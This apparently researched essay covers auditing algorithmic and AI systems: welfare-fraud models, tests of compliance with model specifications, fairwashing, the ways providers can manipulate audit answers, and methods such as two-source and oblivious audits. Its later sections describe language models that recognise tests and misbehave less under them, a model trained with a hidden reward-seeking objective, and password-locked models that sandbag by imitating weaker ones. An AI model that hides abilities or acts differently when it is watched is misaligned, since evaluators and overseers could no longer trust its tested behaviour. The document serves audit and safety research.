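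A provider's own test results can show that it knew about a disparity. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions assessed a model that helps choose which benefit claims to investigate for fraud. In the February 2024 assessment, it found statistically significant disparities for every protected characteristic it analysed, including age, disability and nationality. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that the Public Law Project obtained the document through a freedom-of-information request.

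### Turning a document into a test

An investigator who can also query the system can test whether it follows its provider's published rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish a model specification, which describes how they want their models to behave. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to write one for their official reports. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), this specification must cover the model's principles, how the model should prioritise them, the topics it should refuse, and the system prompt.

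*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) turned 118 published rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 2,360 prompts, 20 for each rule. One language model wrote the prompts, the model under test answered them, and a judge model decided whether each answer followed the rule. In the main comparison, each model judged its own answers. The researchers reasoned that a company's model should at least satisfy the company's rules by its own judgment. Anthropic's model did so 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%.

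These percentages don't estimate how often the models break the rules in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts to produce both good and bad answers. The ranking is also less reliable than one would expect from 2,360 prompts. If results for prompts about the same rule have a correlation of 0.2, the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is only about 1.4 standard errors. The rules used to score Google come from Sparrow, a chatbot described in 2022, and Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, doubts that they still apply to Google's models.

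A low score can also mean that the rule is badly written. One OpenAI rule requires models to try to prevent imminent harm but to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. When models gave CPR instructions, the judges marked the responses as breaking the rule, even though the person in danger needed CPR. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looked for such problems using over 300,000 scenarios in which values conflict. Scenarios on which twelve models disagreed had 5 to 13 times as many violations of the specification and helped expose contradictions and ambiguities in the rules. If two rules contradict each other, no test can show whether a model complies.

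Later studies found that newer models follow the rules more closely. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* split Anthropic's specification into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's into 197, then put models under pressure in long conversations. The violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. The results can't show whether training on the specifications caused the drop or newer models are just better at recognising a test.

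OpenAI's own test gives very different figures. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) found that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec on 72% of 596 prompts and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. GPT-4o therefore failed 28% of OpenAI's simple, everyday prompts but broke the rules in only 11.7% of the outside study's adversarial tests. Strict marking may partly explain the difference, since OpenAI's grader scored answers from 1 to 7 and anything below 6 counted as a failure. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

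OpenAI has also changed its specification since it trained the older models, so some apparent violations may be of rules that didn't exist at the time. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) points out that outsiders don't know which version a given model was trained on.

Other documents help investigators choose or interpret queries. An investigator can use a list of input variables to decide what to vary. If the CV tool's list includes postcode, it is worth sending pairs of CVs that differ only in postcode, a test that an investigator without the list might never think of.

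A system prompt can help an investigator tell whether a chatbot is refusing to answer or is unable to. If a chatbot won't explain how a toxin works, the model may lack the information, or it may have instructions not to answer. A line in the system prompt that forbids the subject suggests a refusal, and the investigator can then try the same question without that line, if the API allows it. If there is no such line, the chatbot may still be refusing because of its training or a filter.

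### Europe's welfare-fraud algorithms

Lighthouse Reports has spent years requesting documents about systems that score welfare recipients for their risk of fraud or error. The Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023), written by the Lighthouse team, describes more than a hundred requests across eight countries. The team found privacy assessments and caseworker handbooks easy to obtain, source code and models hard, and training data very hard. When an agency seemed uncooperative, they asked for technical documents first and requested code and data later.

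| Place | What investigators obtained | What they could test | What they could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | Code, documents, the trained model and, by accident, its training inputs | How each characteristic changed a person's score | Whether errors fell more on some groups |
| Amsterdam | Code, documents and totals that the city calculated | Errors by group, before and after a correction for bias | The individual records behind the totals |
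| France | Complete code and weights for two retired models | Scores for invented people | The current model; errors by group |
| Sweden | A watchdog's data on over 6,000 flagged people | Who the system selected, and who it selected wrongly | How the system produced its scores |

The Rotterdam case illustrates the underspecification argument. The city released the code that built the model, a list of its 315 inputs and their relative importance, and the city's own performance tests. But without the trained model, the reporters couldn't see how different groups scored. The city resisted releasing the model for about a year, arguing that fraudsters would exploit the file. Lighthouse replied that people can hardly change most of the inputs, and that the most influential one was age.

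The city eventually released the model. It refused to release the training data, but sent charts of each variable and accidentally left the data in the charts' code. The reporters used the data to make two copies of the dataset, one with everyone listed as a man and one with everyone listed as a woman, and scored both. The average score was almost 0.02 higher when everyone was listed as a woman. This was about twice the raw difference between women and men, so other characteristics were partly hiding the effect of gender. In a similar test, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely as proficient speakers to score above the threshold for investigation.

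The training data also revealed a weakness that would have been hard to find by querying the model. Only 52 people in the data were under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880. The model gave young people higher scores based on very few examples. But the data didn't show who had committed fraud, so the reporters couldn't tell whether the model made more mistakes about women than men.

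Amsterdam immediately sent its code and documentation to Lighthouse Reports, which found that these weren't enough to verify the city's claims about fairness. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and sent them the totals.

The first version of the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. Among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch, so by that measure it treated Dutch applicants worse. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread unjustified investigations evenly. An outsider could calculate both gaps from the results, but would need the city's explanation to know why it tried to close only the first.

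After the city reweighted the training data, most of the gap it was targeting disappeared in tests. When it tried the model on real applications in the summer of 2023, the bias reappeared in the opposite direction, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often. The city shelved the project that November. Even an accurate report of the successful tests would have been a poor guide to how the model behaved on real applications.

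In France, the welfare agency CNAF answered a request in 2021 with code in which it had hidden the variables, as Lighthouse Reports' *France’s Digital Inquisition* recounts. After digital rights groups campaigned for disclosure, it released complete code for the models it had used from 2010 to 2020. These were simple enough for the document to contain the whole model. Each answer to 33 questions adds a fixed amount to a raw score, and

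risk = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−raw score))

Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* used 0.6 as an approximate threshold for investigation. Someone with a risk score of 0.52 would cross it if their raw score rose by about 0.33. The reporters found that the time since a person's last email to the agency could be enough to cause that rise. They also calculated an average risk score of 0.33 for a family with a stable income and 0.66 for a person who works and receives disability benefit.

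Those averages describe a model that CNAF has retired, applied to invented people who may combine traits that seldom occur together. The agency hid most of the variable names for the model it has used since 2020. According to ENAR's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), ten organisations joined a legal challenge to CNAF's scoring in January 2026. Fifteen others had begun the challenge just over a year earlier.

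For three years, Sweden's Social Insurance Agency rejected nearly every request from reporters, including requests for figures it had already published. Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes how they obtained the dataset behind a watchdog's 2018 report. The data showed that the system selected women, migrants, people on low incomes and people without a university education too often, and was more likely to flag them when they had done nothing wrong. The reporters could measure these wrongful flags because the Swedish data included outcomes. They could not do so in Rotterdam, although the city had given them far more material. The Swedish agency stopped using its system in 2025, during an inspection by the data protection authority.

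### Taking the provider's word

Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. In the 2025 edition, the average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. That edition changed some questions and added companies, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that individual companies became more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models after release. A high score also doesn't establish that the disclosed information is true.

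Evaluators who work with a company have the same problem. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" when it evaluated GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. Charnock and colleagues add that OpenAI gave METR an attestation, or formal statement, that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. They place yes-or-no attestations in the minimal tier.

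An attestation is useful only to the extent that a company with something to hide would be reluctant to sign it. Specific wording helps, because a false answer to a precise question is harder to pass off as a misunderstanding.

In this case, readers couldn't judge the checklist's wording for themselves. Sato, commenting for METR, confirmed that the public GPT-5 report left it out, though the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions. OpenAI also supplied questionnaire answers for the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and METR (2026) disclosed that the company's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

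Outsiders can check some documents against a system's behaviour, as in the specification tests. Statements about training data are much harder to check, since membership inference usually fails on large models. As Chan points out, a developer is unlikely to write an objectionable aim into a published specification, so a model could follow its specification perfectly and still have such an aim. Chan adds that pressure to publish good compliance figures could lead developers to make their rules vaguer or drop the difficult ones.

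Chan suggests that hardware in the provider's data centre could sign a statement that the system prompt in use matches the published one. Chan also wants developers to describe how they prevent unauthorised changes to a prompt. In July 2025, such a change led xAI's Grok to make frequent antisemitic comments, but the risk framework xAI issued the following month described no measures to prevent further unauthorised changes.

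## Whether the tested interface matches the system people use

The system prompt a company publishes may not be the one it runs. Similarly, an investigator who tests a system through one channel and draws conclusions about another is assuming that the two behave alike. They often differ, usually for ordinary engineering reasons but occasionally because the provider is trying to pass a test.

### Ordinary differences between channels

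The CV tool's vendor might update the model behind its API three weeks before updating the employers' portal. The portal might also run a filter for spam applications, which API queries bypass. Either could make an API audit wrong about the portal, though neither decision has to do with investigators.

Wang, Ho and Koyejo compared chatbots' API answers with the ones users received and found that the differences can be large. Wang, Baumann and colleagues concluded that benchmark scores from an API don't reliably transfer to chat websites.

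More API queries don't correct for a difference between the API and the app. If an API audit measures an error rate of 20% with a standard error of half a point, but the app's true rate is 12%, another 10,000 API queries will only make the investigator more certain of a figure that is wrong for the app.

### The election-answers test

A dispute of this kind arose before the US midterms in November 2026. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbot products, using questions from common Google searches about 63 close races. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) gives the October results. On voting logistics, 13.9% of answers were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated,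 compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

McQue (2026) reported the findings for NPR the day before the election, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out that the testers had done part of the research through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The testers answered that they had separately compared Claude's API and web responses and found them similar.

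Anthropic's objection is plausible, since the standing instructions in its apps don't apply to the API. But Anthropic raised only a possibility, and it was better placed than anyone to run the same questions through both the apps and the API and publish the difference.

The strength of the testers' reply depends on how many answers they compared. Suppose they took 100 from each channel and found a third of the answers wrong in each. The 95% interval on the difference would be about 13 points either way, so the website's true error rate could still be 20%. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take about 680 answers per channel, or fewer if both channels received the same questions.

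The comparison could also be out of date. Anthropic said it had recently updated Claude's default instructions on Claude.ai to improve its responses to requests for voting advice. Such a change affects the website but not the API.

Usage also changed as the election approached. In Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), a one-week sample of 250,000 conversations suggested that about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting, and that about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the share about elections or voting was over 5% on Election Day. People were also much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and ballot measures than in prominent contests. The earlier sample is therefore a poor guide to what voters asked on Election Day, and outsiders must rely on Anthropic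 for both sets of figures.

### Research APIs with missing data

Some platforms offer a research API that is supposed to return the same posts and figures that users see. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues) cites researchers who found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official API and its public interface during the 2024 European Parliament elections. In *TikTok's Research API: Problems Without Explanations*, Entrena-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used the API to look up videos from users' donated records. It returned no data for about one in eight, including some ads and some of TikTok's own videos.

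If the gaps were random, they would do little harm, because losing an eighth of a sample raises the standard error by only about 7%. Systematic gaps are more serious. If the API leaves out ads, a researcher who wants to know what share of political videos are paid ads will get the wrong answer, however large the sample.

None of this shows that TikTok was hiding anything. Large databases have bugs, and providers make mistakes that don't obviously help them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) mentions data from Facebook whose errors undermined published academic work. In both cases, the investigators needed another record to discover that anything was wrong.

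### Meta and the Japanese regulators

A Reuters investigation, republished by Carrier Management (2025), describes a more deliberate case. In 2024, Japanese regulators were searching Meta's Ad Library, a public database of the ads on Facebook and Instagram, to judge how well the company was dealing with scam ads. Internal documents show that Meta had noticed they were doing this.

Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users most often searched for in the library to find scams. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted fraudulent-looking ads from both the library and the platforms. After a few months, a memo recorded fewer than 100 such ads in the latest week and none in its last four days. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the advertiser identity checks that Meta had feared. Meta added the tactic to a "general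 global playbook" for use in other countries.

Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said this was not misleading because the ads disappeared from the platforms as well. He is right that users saw fewer of those ads, but the regulators were using their searches as a sample, and the clean-up made the sample unrepresentative. If 10,000 scam ads are running and the regulators' usual keywords find 500, deleting those 500 reduces the regulators' count to zero but leaves 95% of the scam ads in place.

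The documents also state that the clean-up was meant to make problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Regulators could have protected themselves by changing their keywords often or by drawing ads at random, if the library had allowed it.

### Fairwashing

Fairwashing means making a system look compliant to investigators while it behaves differently for users. Aïvodji and colleagues introduced the term in 2019 for misleading explanations of a model's decisions, and later papers extended it to misleading answers. The Japanese case is borderline because the deleted ads disappeared for users too. A clear case would be a CV-screening vendor that gives regulators a dedicated audit API connected to a model with no gap between men and women, but sells employers a different model.

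If the audit API is the investigator's only source, no analysis of its answers can reveal the substitution. An honest vendor whose real product is the compliant model would give the same answer to every query as the dishonest vendor, so any test based on those answers would give the same verdict on both. If the test involves chance, each verdict is equally likely for both vendors, so a test that flags the dishonest vendor 90% of the time would also flag the honest one 90% of the time.

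The argument holds for any number of queries, provided that the vendor can tell audit queries from customers' queries, some compliant set of answers exists, and the investigator knows nothing else about how the real system behaves. A dedicated audit API automatically meets the first condition. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues add that a regulator should treat unfairness and fairwashing as separate findings, because a platform can be unfair without being dishonest, or the reverse.

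### How many answers the provider has to change

A vendor can make the tested interface behave differently from the system people use by running the same model and changing some of its answers before they reach the investigator.

Suppose a rule requires women's selection rate to be at least a fraction *t* of men's. Men's rate is *Y* and the true ratio is *m*, so women's rate is *mY*. On the audit API, the vendor turns a share *γ* of the women's rejections into acceptances, which raises their apparent rate to

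*mY* + *γ*(1 − *mY*)

Dividing by *Y* gives the apparent ratio, *m* + *γ*(1/*Y* − *m*). Setting this equal to *t* and solving gives

*γ* = (*t* − *m*) / (1/*Y* − *m*)

Among the employer's 200 applicants, the men's rate was 60% and the women's was 30%, so *m* is 0.5. To reach a ratio of 0.8, the vendor has to change 0.3/1.167, or about 26%, of the women's rejections. That is 18 of 70, which raises the women's rate to 48%. If the investigator allows for sampling error, the vendor can change somewhat fewer.

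Small excesses are much easier to hide. Godinot and colleagues show that when the measure is the demographic parity gap, the number of changed answers has to be at least

(true gap − allowed gap) × (queries in the smaller group)

With 400 queries split equally between two groups, one changed answer moves a group's rate by half a percentage point, so a vendor whose gap is one percentage point above the limit has to change only two answers to meet it. If the smaller group had only 40 of the 400 queries, changing one answer in that group would be enough.

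An investigator can try to catch this with verification queries, whose true answers are already known from somewhere else. They might come from submitting the same CV through the public portal under an ordinary applicant's name. If the audit has *n* queries, the vendor changes *c* answers and the investigator has *k* verification queries, the chance that at least one exposes a change is about

1 − (1 − *qc*/*n*)ᵏ

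where *q* is the chance that the vendor fails to recognise a verification query for what it is. With two changes in 400, five verification queries and *q* at 80%, the result is 1 − 0.996⁵, or about 2%. Raising it to 95% would take roughly 750 verification queries, more than the whole audit contains.

Larger deceptions are easier to detect. Concealing 20 points takes 40 changes, and 20 verification queries would detect the deception about 81% of the time. Verification queries therefore give reasonable protection against a large deception, but hardly any when a vendor is just over the limit.

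### Private prior knowledge

Investigators often know something about what the right answers should be. For a system that removes harmful posts, an investigator could collect posts that any reasonable moderator would allow and others that any would remove. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies how far such a labelled dataset can expose a platform that alters its answers.

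The investigator sends the posts and checks whether the answers satisfy the fairness rule and whether they agree with the labels about as well as a competent system's would. The platform's best strategy for passing both checks is to change as few answers as possible while still satisfying the fairness rule.

The labels have to stay private, because a platform that knows them can search for a set of answers that is both fair and accurate enough. The method assumes that at least one such set exists, since otherwise every platform would fail. It also assumes that an honest platform always agrees with the labels well enough to pass.

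The more honest mistakes an investigator tolerates, the more a platform can hide. Suppose the investigator has 400 labelled posts, half from each group, and suspects manipulation if there are 60 or more errors. A platform whose real system makes 40 errors could change 19 correct answers to wrong ones and stay below the threshold. Each change moves one group's rate by half a percentage point, so the platform could hide a gap of 9.5 points between the groups. It could hide a larger gap if some of the changes happened to correct existing errors.

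The method fails completely if the labels show no gap between the groups. A biased platform that closes the gap in its answers then tends to move them closer to the labels, so the manipulation makes the system look more accurate.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the idea on celebrity photographs and on US census records used to predict whether a person was employed. To manipulate the audit, they applied four standard methods for repairing unfair models to the audit answers only. Depending on the dataset and model, a platform could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers then increased the audit from 100 examples to 5,000, with a threshold based on the most accurate model they could train. For predicting whether a celebrity was smiling, the gap a platform could hide shrank to zero. In the other three settings shown, a platform could still hide some of the gap with 5,000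 examples.

Whether someone is smiling is easy to judge, so good models nearly agree and the investigator can set a strict threshold. Hiring is at the other extreme. Experienced recruiters disagree about who deserves an interview, so a vendor could probably change many of its answers for the audit without being detected, even if the investigator had a private set of labelled CVs.

### The two-source audit

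Another approach takes its reference answers from the real system. In the two-source audit of Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, the investigator measures fairness through the audit API and checks some of the answers against a trusted second source, which is evidence of the system's behaviour that the provider doesn't control. The ordinary user interface is an obvious candidate for this second source.

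If the two sources should match exactly, as with a research API that returns public posts, one mismatch shows that the API is unfaithful. The mismatch doesn't show intent, as TikTok's missing videos illustrate. Usually, though, the sources differ even when everyone is honest. The CV tool's audit API might have a field for gender, while the portal receives only a name, so the investigator has to guess gender from that. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues used a rule based on the name's last letter, which was right for 94.2% of the French names in their data.

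The investigator therefore needs to know how many mismatches to expect from honest errors. At an error rate of 5.8%, 127 cross-checks with an honest vendor would produce about seven mismatches. There would be a less than 5% chance of 13 or more, so a count that high would be evidence of manipulation. If the vendor had changed the answers for 18 of every 200 applicants, as in the earlier example, the investigator would expect about 17 mismatches.

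The researchers tried this in a simulation with census data, in which a model predicted whether people earned over $50,000. The model selected women at 0.24 times the rate of men, and the simulated platform turned 32% of women's rejections into acceptances on the audit API. An audit of 750 queries, including 127 cross-checks, detected the manipulation 70% of the time. The paper's own formula gives a higher figure for these settings, so the 70% is best read as approximate. Using around 340 cross-checks made detection nearly certain, but left fewer queries for measuring the ratio of women's to men's selection rates.

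The investigator must estimate the expected mismatch rate without the provider's input. If the provider persuaded the investigator that honest differences affect 15% of cases, about 19 mismatches in 127 would look normal, and the 17 caused by the provider's manipulation would raise no suspicion. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recommend estimating the rate from outside sources such as a census.

That works for guessing gender from names, but it is much harder when the product itself causes the differences. Claude's website and API have different instructions, so they can answer a voter's question differently without any deception. Outsiders can't easily say how often the answers should differ. Anthropic could, but a dishonest company in its position would have a reason to exaggerate how often.

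The method also depends on the user interface showing investigators what it shows ordinary users. A platform that recognises the investigators' accounts can show them the compliant version too, and then neither source reveals what ordinary users see. Investigators can change IP addresses and imitate normal behaviour, but they face the same difficulties as in any study that uses sock puppets. Records donated by real users avoid most of this problem, particularly if the platform produced them before anyone announced an audit.

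### Oblivious audits

A provider can easily manipulate an audit when it knows exactly which answers count. In August 2026, Godinot and colleagues proposed an oblivious audit, in which the provider must answer a large set of candidate queries without learning which ones the investigator will use.

The two sides first agree on a set of CVs, perhaps 2,000. The vendor runs its tool on all of them and sends the investigator a digest, a cryptographic fingerprint of the results that prevents the vendor from changing them later. The investigator then picks 400 CVs at random and uses private information retrieval to get only those results.

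A toy version has four stored answers: 1, 0, 1 and 1. To get the third, the investigator encrypts the list 0, 0, 1, 0 and sends it. The vendor multiplies each encrypted number by the matching answer and adds up the results, which it can do without decrypting anything:

0×1 + 0×0 + 1×1 + 0×1 = 1

The investigator decrypts the total to get the third answer. The vendor has used every answer in the calculation and can't tell which one the investigator wanted. The researchers measured about 0.12 seconds for a retrieval from a one-gibibyte database, so the delay is no real obstacle.

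The researchers then calculated how often verification queries would catch a provider that wanted to hide half its gap and pass with 80% probability. They assumed that the provider failed to recognise 80% of those queries. The candidate set was twice the size of the audit.

| Dataset and groups compared | Verification queries | Caught in an ordinary audit | Caught in an oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|---|
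| COMPAS, by race | 20 | 37% | 60% |
| COMPAS, by race | 50 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit-card defaults, by gender | 50 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 50 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Detection was poor for hate speech because the gap was tiny and one group made up only 8% of the data, so very few changes were enough.

The improvement in the table is less secure than it looks, because it depends on how much of its gap the provider is assumed to hide. For COMPAS, the provider changes 39 of 1,389 answers (2.8%) in the ordinary audit and 156 of 2,778 (5.6%) in the oblivious one. The chance of detection depends on this share, which doubles only because the calculation has the provider erase its whole gap in the oblivious audit instead of half. If the provider hid only half, it would change about 78 answers, the same share as in the ordinary audit.

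That assumption rests on a theorem about how far the provider has to overcorrect, since it doesn't know which candidates the investigator will draw. But the theorem only gives a number of changes that is sufficient to pass with the desired probability, and fewer might also be enough. In all seven settings the researchers tested, the theorem's safety margin was larger than the allowed gap, so they used the number of changes that brings the gap to zero.

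A provider willing to rely on ordinary sampling statistics could make fewer changes. For COMPAS, a rough calculation suggests that about 95 changes would give it an 80% chance of passing. Twenty verification queries would then catch the provider about 42% of the time, only slightly more often than in the ordinary audit.

Hiding the queries also does not avoid the basic proof about a single source. The vendor can use a compliant model to answer all 2,000 candidates, and the investigator's random 400 will look fine. Only the verification queries connect the audit to the real product. The protocol more certainly prevents the vendor from tailoring its answers to the 400 CVs that count. Godinot and colleagues call it a proof of concept and note that fully private queries would make it stronger, though the necessary encryption is still slow.

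### Changes after the audit

A provider can also answer every audit query honestly and change the system afterwards, possibly without bad intentions. Meta and outside academics studied how Facebook's ranking affected polarisation around the 2020 US election, and critics later found that the algorithm had behaved differently during the study than before it. Readers who took the results to describe Facebook's normal ranking could have been misled.

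Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much damage a hostile company could do while remaining consistent with the audit. The company may deploy any new model that gives the same answers on the *B* cases the investigator checked. Let *N* be the number of people whose answers it could change to widen the gap, and *s* the size of the larger group. However well the investigator chose the cases, the company can widen the gap by at least

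(*N* − *B*) / *s*

Among the 200 applicants, the company could accept the 40 rejected men and reject the 30 accepted women, so *N* is 70. If the investigator checked 20 of those 70, the company could still change the other 50 decisions and widen the gap from 30 points to 80. A random check of 20 applicants would include only about seven of the 70, so the company could widen the gap to about 93 points.

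This is a worst case, which assumes that the company wants as much discrimination as possible and that its model can memorise any pattern of answers. When Verma and colleagues limited the company to training ordinary models, the gaps were smaller than the bound. Larger audits reduced them further but did not eliminate them.

Choosing queries carefully protects less against manipulation as models become more flexible. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a platform's model can fit any data, no way of choosing queries beats random sampling under this kind of manipulation. Yan and Zhang's manipulation-proof method works for simple models because a few answers determine most of the others, whereas 400 answers from a large neural network do little to determine the next one.

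An investigator who retests the system a year later should use new CVs, because a company that had saved its answers to the old ones would pass the same test again. If the API provides log-probabilities, monitoring them can show when to retest sooner.

### Models that recognise a test

The provider must choose to carry out any of these manipulations. A language model can also behave differently under test without the provider intending it, because the model has learned to distinguish test questions from real use. Tests often have recognizable features, such as an implausibly convenient opportunity to misbehave or a company with no employees beyond the three people in the prompt.

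For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human comparison group and 0.5 for guessing.

That study shows that models can tell the difference, but not that they act on it. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides some evidence that they do. When researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some scenarios. The experiment required white-box access, and the suppression could have had other effects.

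In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large panel led by Yoshua Bengio, reported that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often, which makes testing before release less reliable. Apollo Research warned that a model's reasoning text may not reveal that the model has made this distinction.

A model that recognises only some tests can still appear safer than it is. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 2% of a certain kind of request, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognised none of the tests, 300 test prompts would almost certainly produce at least one harmful answer. If it recognised 90% of them, the harmful rate in the test would fall to 0.2%, and the chance of seeing no harmful answers in 300 prompts would be about 55%.

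The remedies for fairwashing are hard to apply to a model that can recognize when it is being tested. An oblivious audit hides which of the 2,000 candidate queries count, but the model can still respond differently to all 2,000 if they all look like test questions. Using an ordinary user account helps only if the prompts also read like a user's. Conversations donated by real users give investigators a better comparison, because the model produced those answers when nobody was testing it.

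## Whether query access is enough

An investigator who can only send queries must assume that the answers are typical of the system's behavior elsewhere. People who audit algorithms disagree about how much this matters. Casper and colleagues make five claims against audits that rely on black-box access alone. Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, answered each of them in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), on the blog mathbabe.

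| Claim by Casper and colleagues | O'Neil's reply |
|---|---|
| A system has too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and miss unusual failures | Auditors can use all the historical data they can get, which shows how the system treated actual people |
| Auditors can't study the parts of a system separately | True, but an audit decides whether something is going wrong, not where |
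| Results can mislead, because a system may pass tests for discrimination while its reasoning is biased | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests |
| Explanations built from queries are often unreliable | True, because explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense |
| Queries give little help with repairs | True, but repairs are an engineer's job, and an auditor who also made them would have a conflict of interest |

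### Purpose and fact

O'Neil calls all five claims wrong, but accepts that black-box access can't separate a system's parts, explain its decisions reliably or guide repairs. The disagreement on those points is about what an audit is for. An auditor can test whether the CV tool rejects too many women without knowing whether the fault lies in the model, the cut-off or the form. Advising the vendor on what to change requires locating the fault, since the experience rule and the sex-based rule would need different repairs.

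O'Neil mentions the health-care algorithm as a case where an auditor only needs to find that a group is treated unfairly. Patients' records were enough to reveal the unfair treatment, but not to explain it.

The law sometimes also requires the reasons for a decision. Casper and colleagues note that people harmed by automated decisions in the European Union may have a right to an explanation, which may entitle them to a remedy. O'Neil's view of explanations is little help to a court hearing such a case, although the duty to explain would presumably fall on the company, not its auditor.

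The claims about unusual failures and misleading results are factual, but the two sides are partly discussing different systems. O'Neil audits tools that have already made decisions about many people, and relies on records of those decisions. Strictly speaking, this isn't black-box access, because the auditor doesn't choose the inputs. (O'Neil adds that some companies follow the auditor's instructions instead of handing over data.) Records can reveal past harms that no auditor would have thought to test for. But an unused model has no such records, and Casper and colleagues are writing largely about state-of-the-art models, which auditors may examine before release.

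O'Neil's reply on misleading results depends on the word "consistently". Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the tests can change the system's answers on those cases and leave the underlying flaw in place. O'Neil doesn't address this tactic, though decisions made before the audit give some protection against it.

Casper and colleagues illustrate what deeper access could add with the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. With queries alone, the only way to argue that a model doesn't pander to users' politics is to collect examples in which it didn't. An auditor who can see the activations can also train a classifier to predict from them whether a user is liberal or conservative. If the classifier fails, the model probably has no information about the user's politics to act on. This inference depends on how good the classifier is, and Casper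 and colleagues accept that such methods are imperfect. Queries also can't rule out backdoors, because under standard cryptographic assumptions a developer can plant one that no feasible number of queries would expose.

Cen and Alur argue that query access is the minimum for a meaningful audit but not always sufficient. In their view, an answer obtained directly from a system is firmer evidence about that system than a document or a dataset. An auditor can use the same test on any vendor's tool and keep using it after the vendor rebuilds the model. Queries also cost little enough to repeat often, and they don't require the vendor to reveal its code.

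Cen and Alur accept that queries can't show a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, and may not provide what someone needs for a legal claim. To fill these gaps, they would add other information, such as log-probabilities or access to a related open model. They think full access to the training pipeline is often unnecessary, because an audit procedure meant for many systems can't be tailored to each one. An audit based only on historical data would fall below the minimum they set.

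### Hidden objectives and hidden abilities

Researchers can test whether deeper access reveals problems that queries miss. They plant a known fault in a model, give investigators different kinds of access, and see who finds it.

In the best-known exercise of this kind, run in 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective, a goal it pursues but doesn't reveal when asked. The objective was to get high scores from the scoring system used in its training, even where that system made mistakes. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams detected the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only query the model through an API.

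The API team's failure suggests, but only weakly, that query access was not enough. If access had made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the API team. The three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show which mattered more.

More access helped much less in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A model sandbags when it conceals its true abilities during a test. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

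In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, which are small programs that check a model's activations for signs of deception. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They then classified two of the five correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for coin tosses.

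Queries failed mainly because the sandbaggers had learned to imitate the answers of an actual weaker model, so without the password they appeared to lack the ability. The probes detected deception in one sandbagger, but the honest models' odd habits also triggered them.

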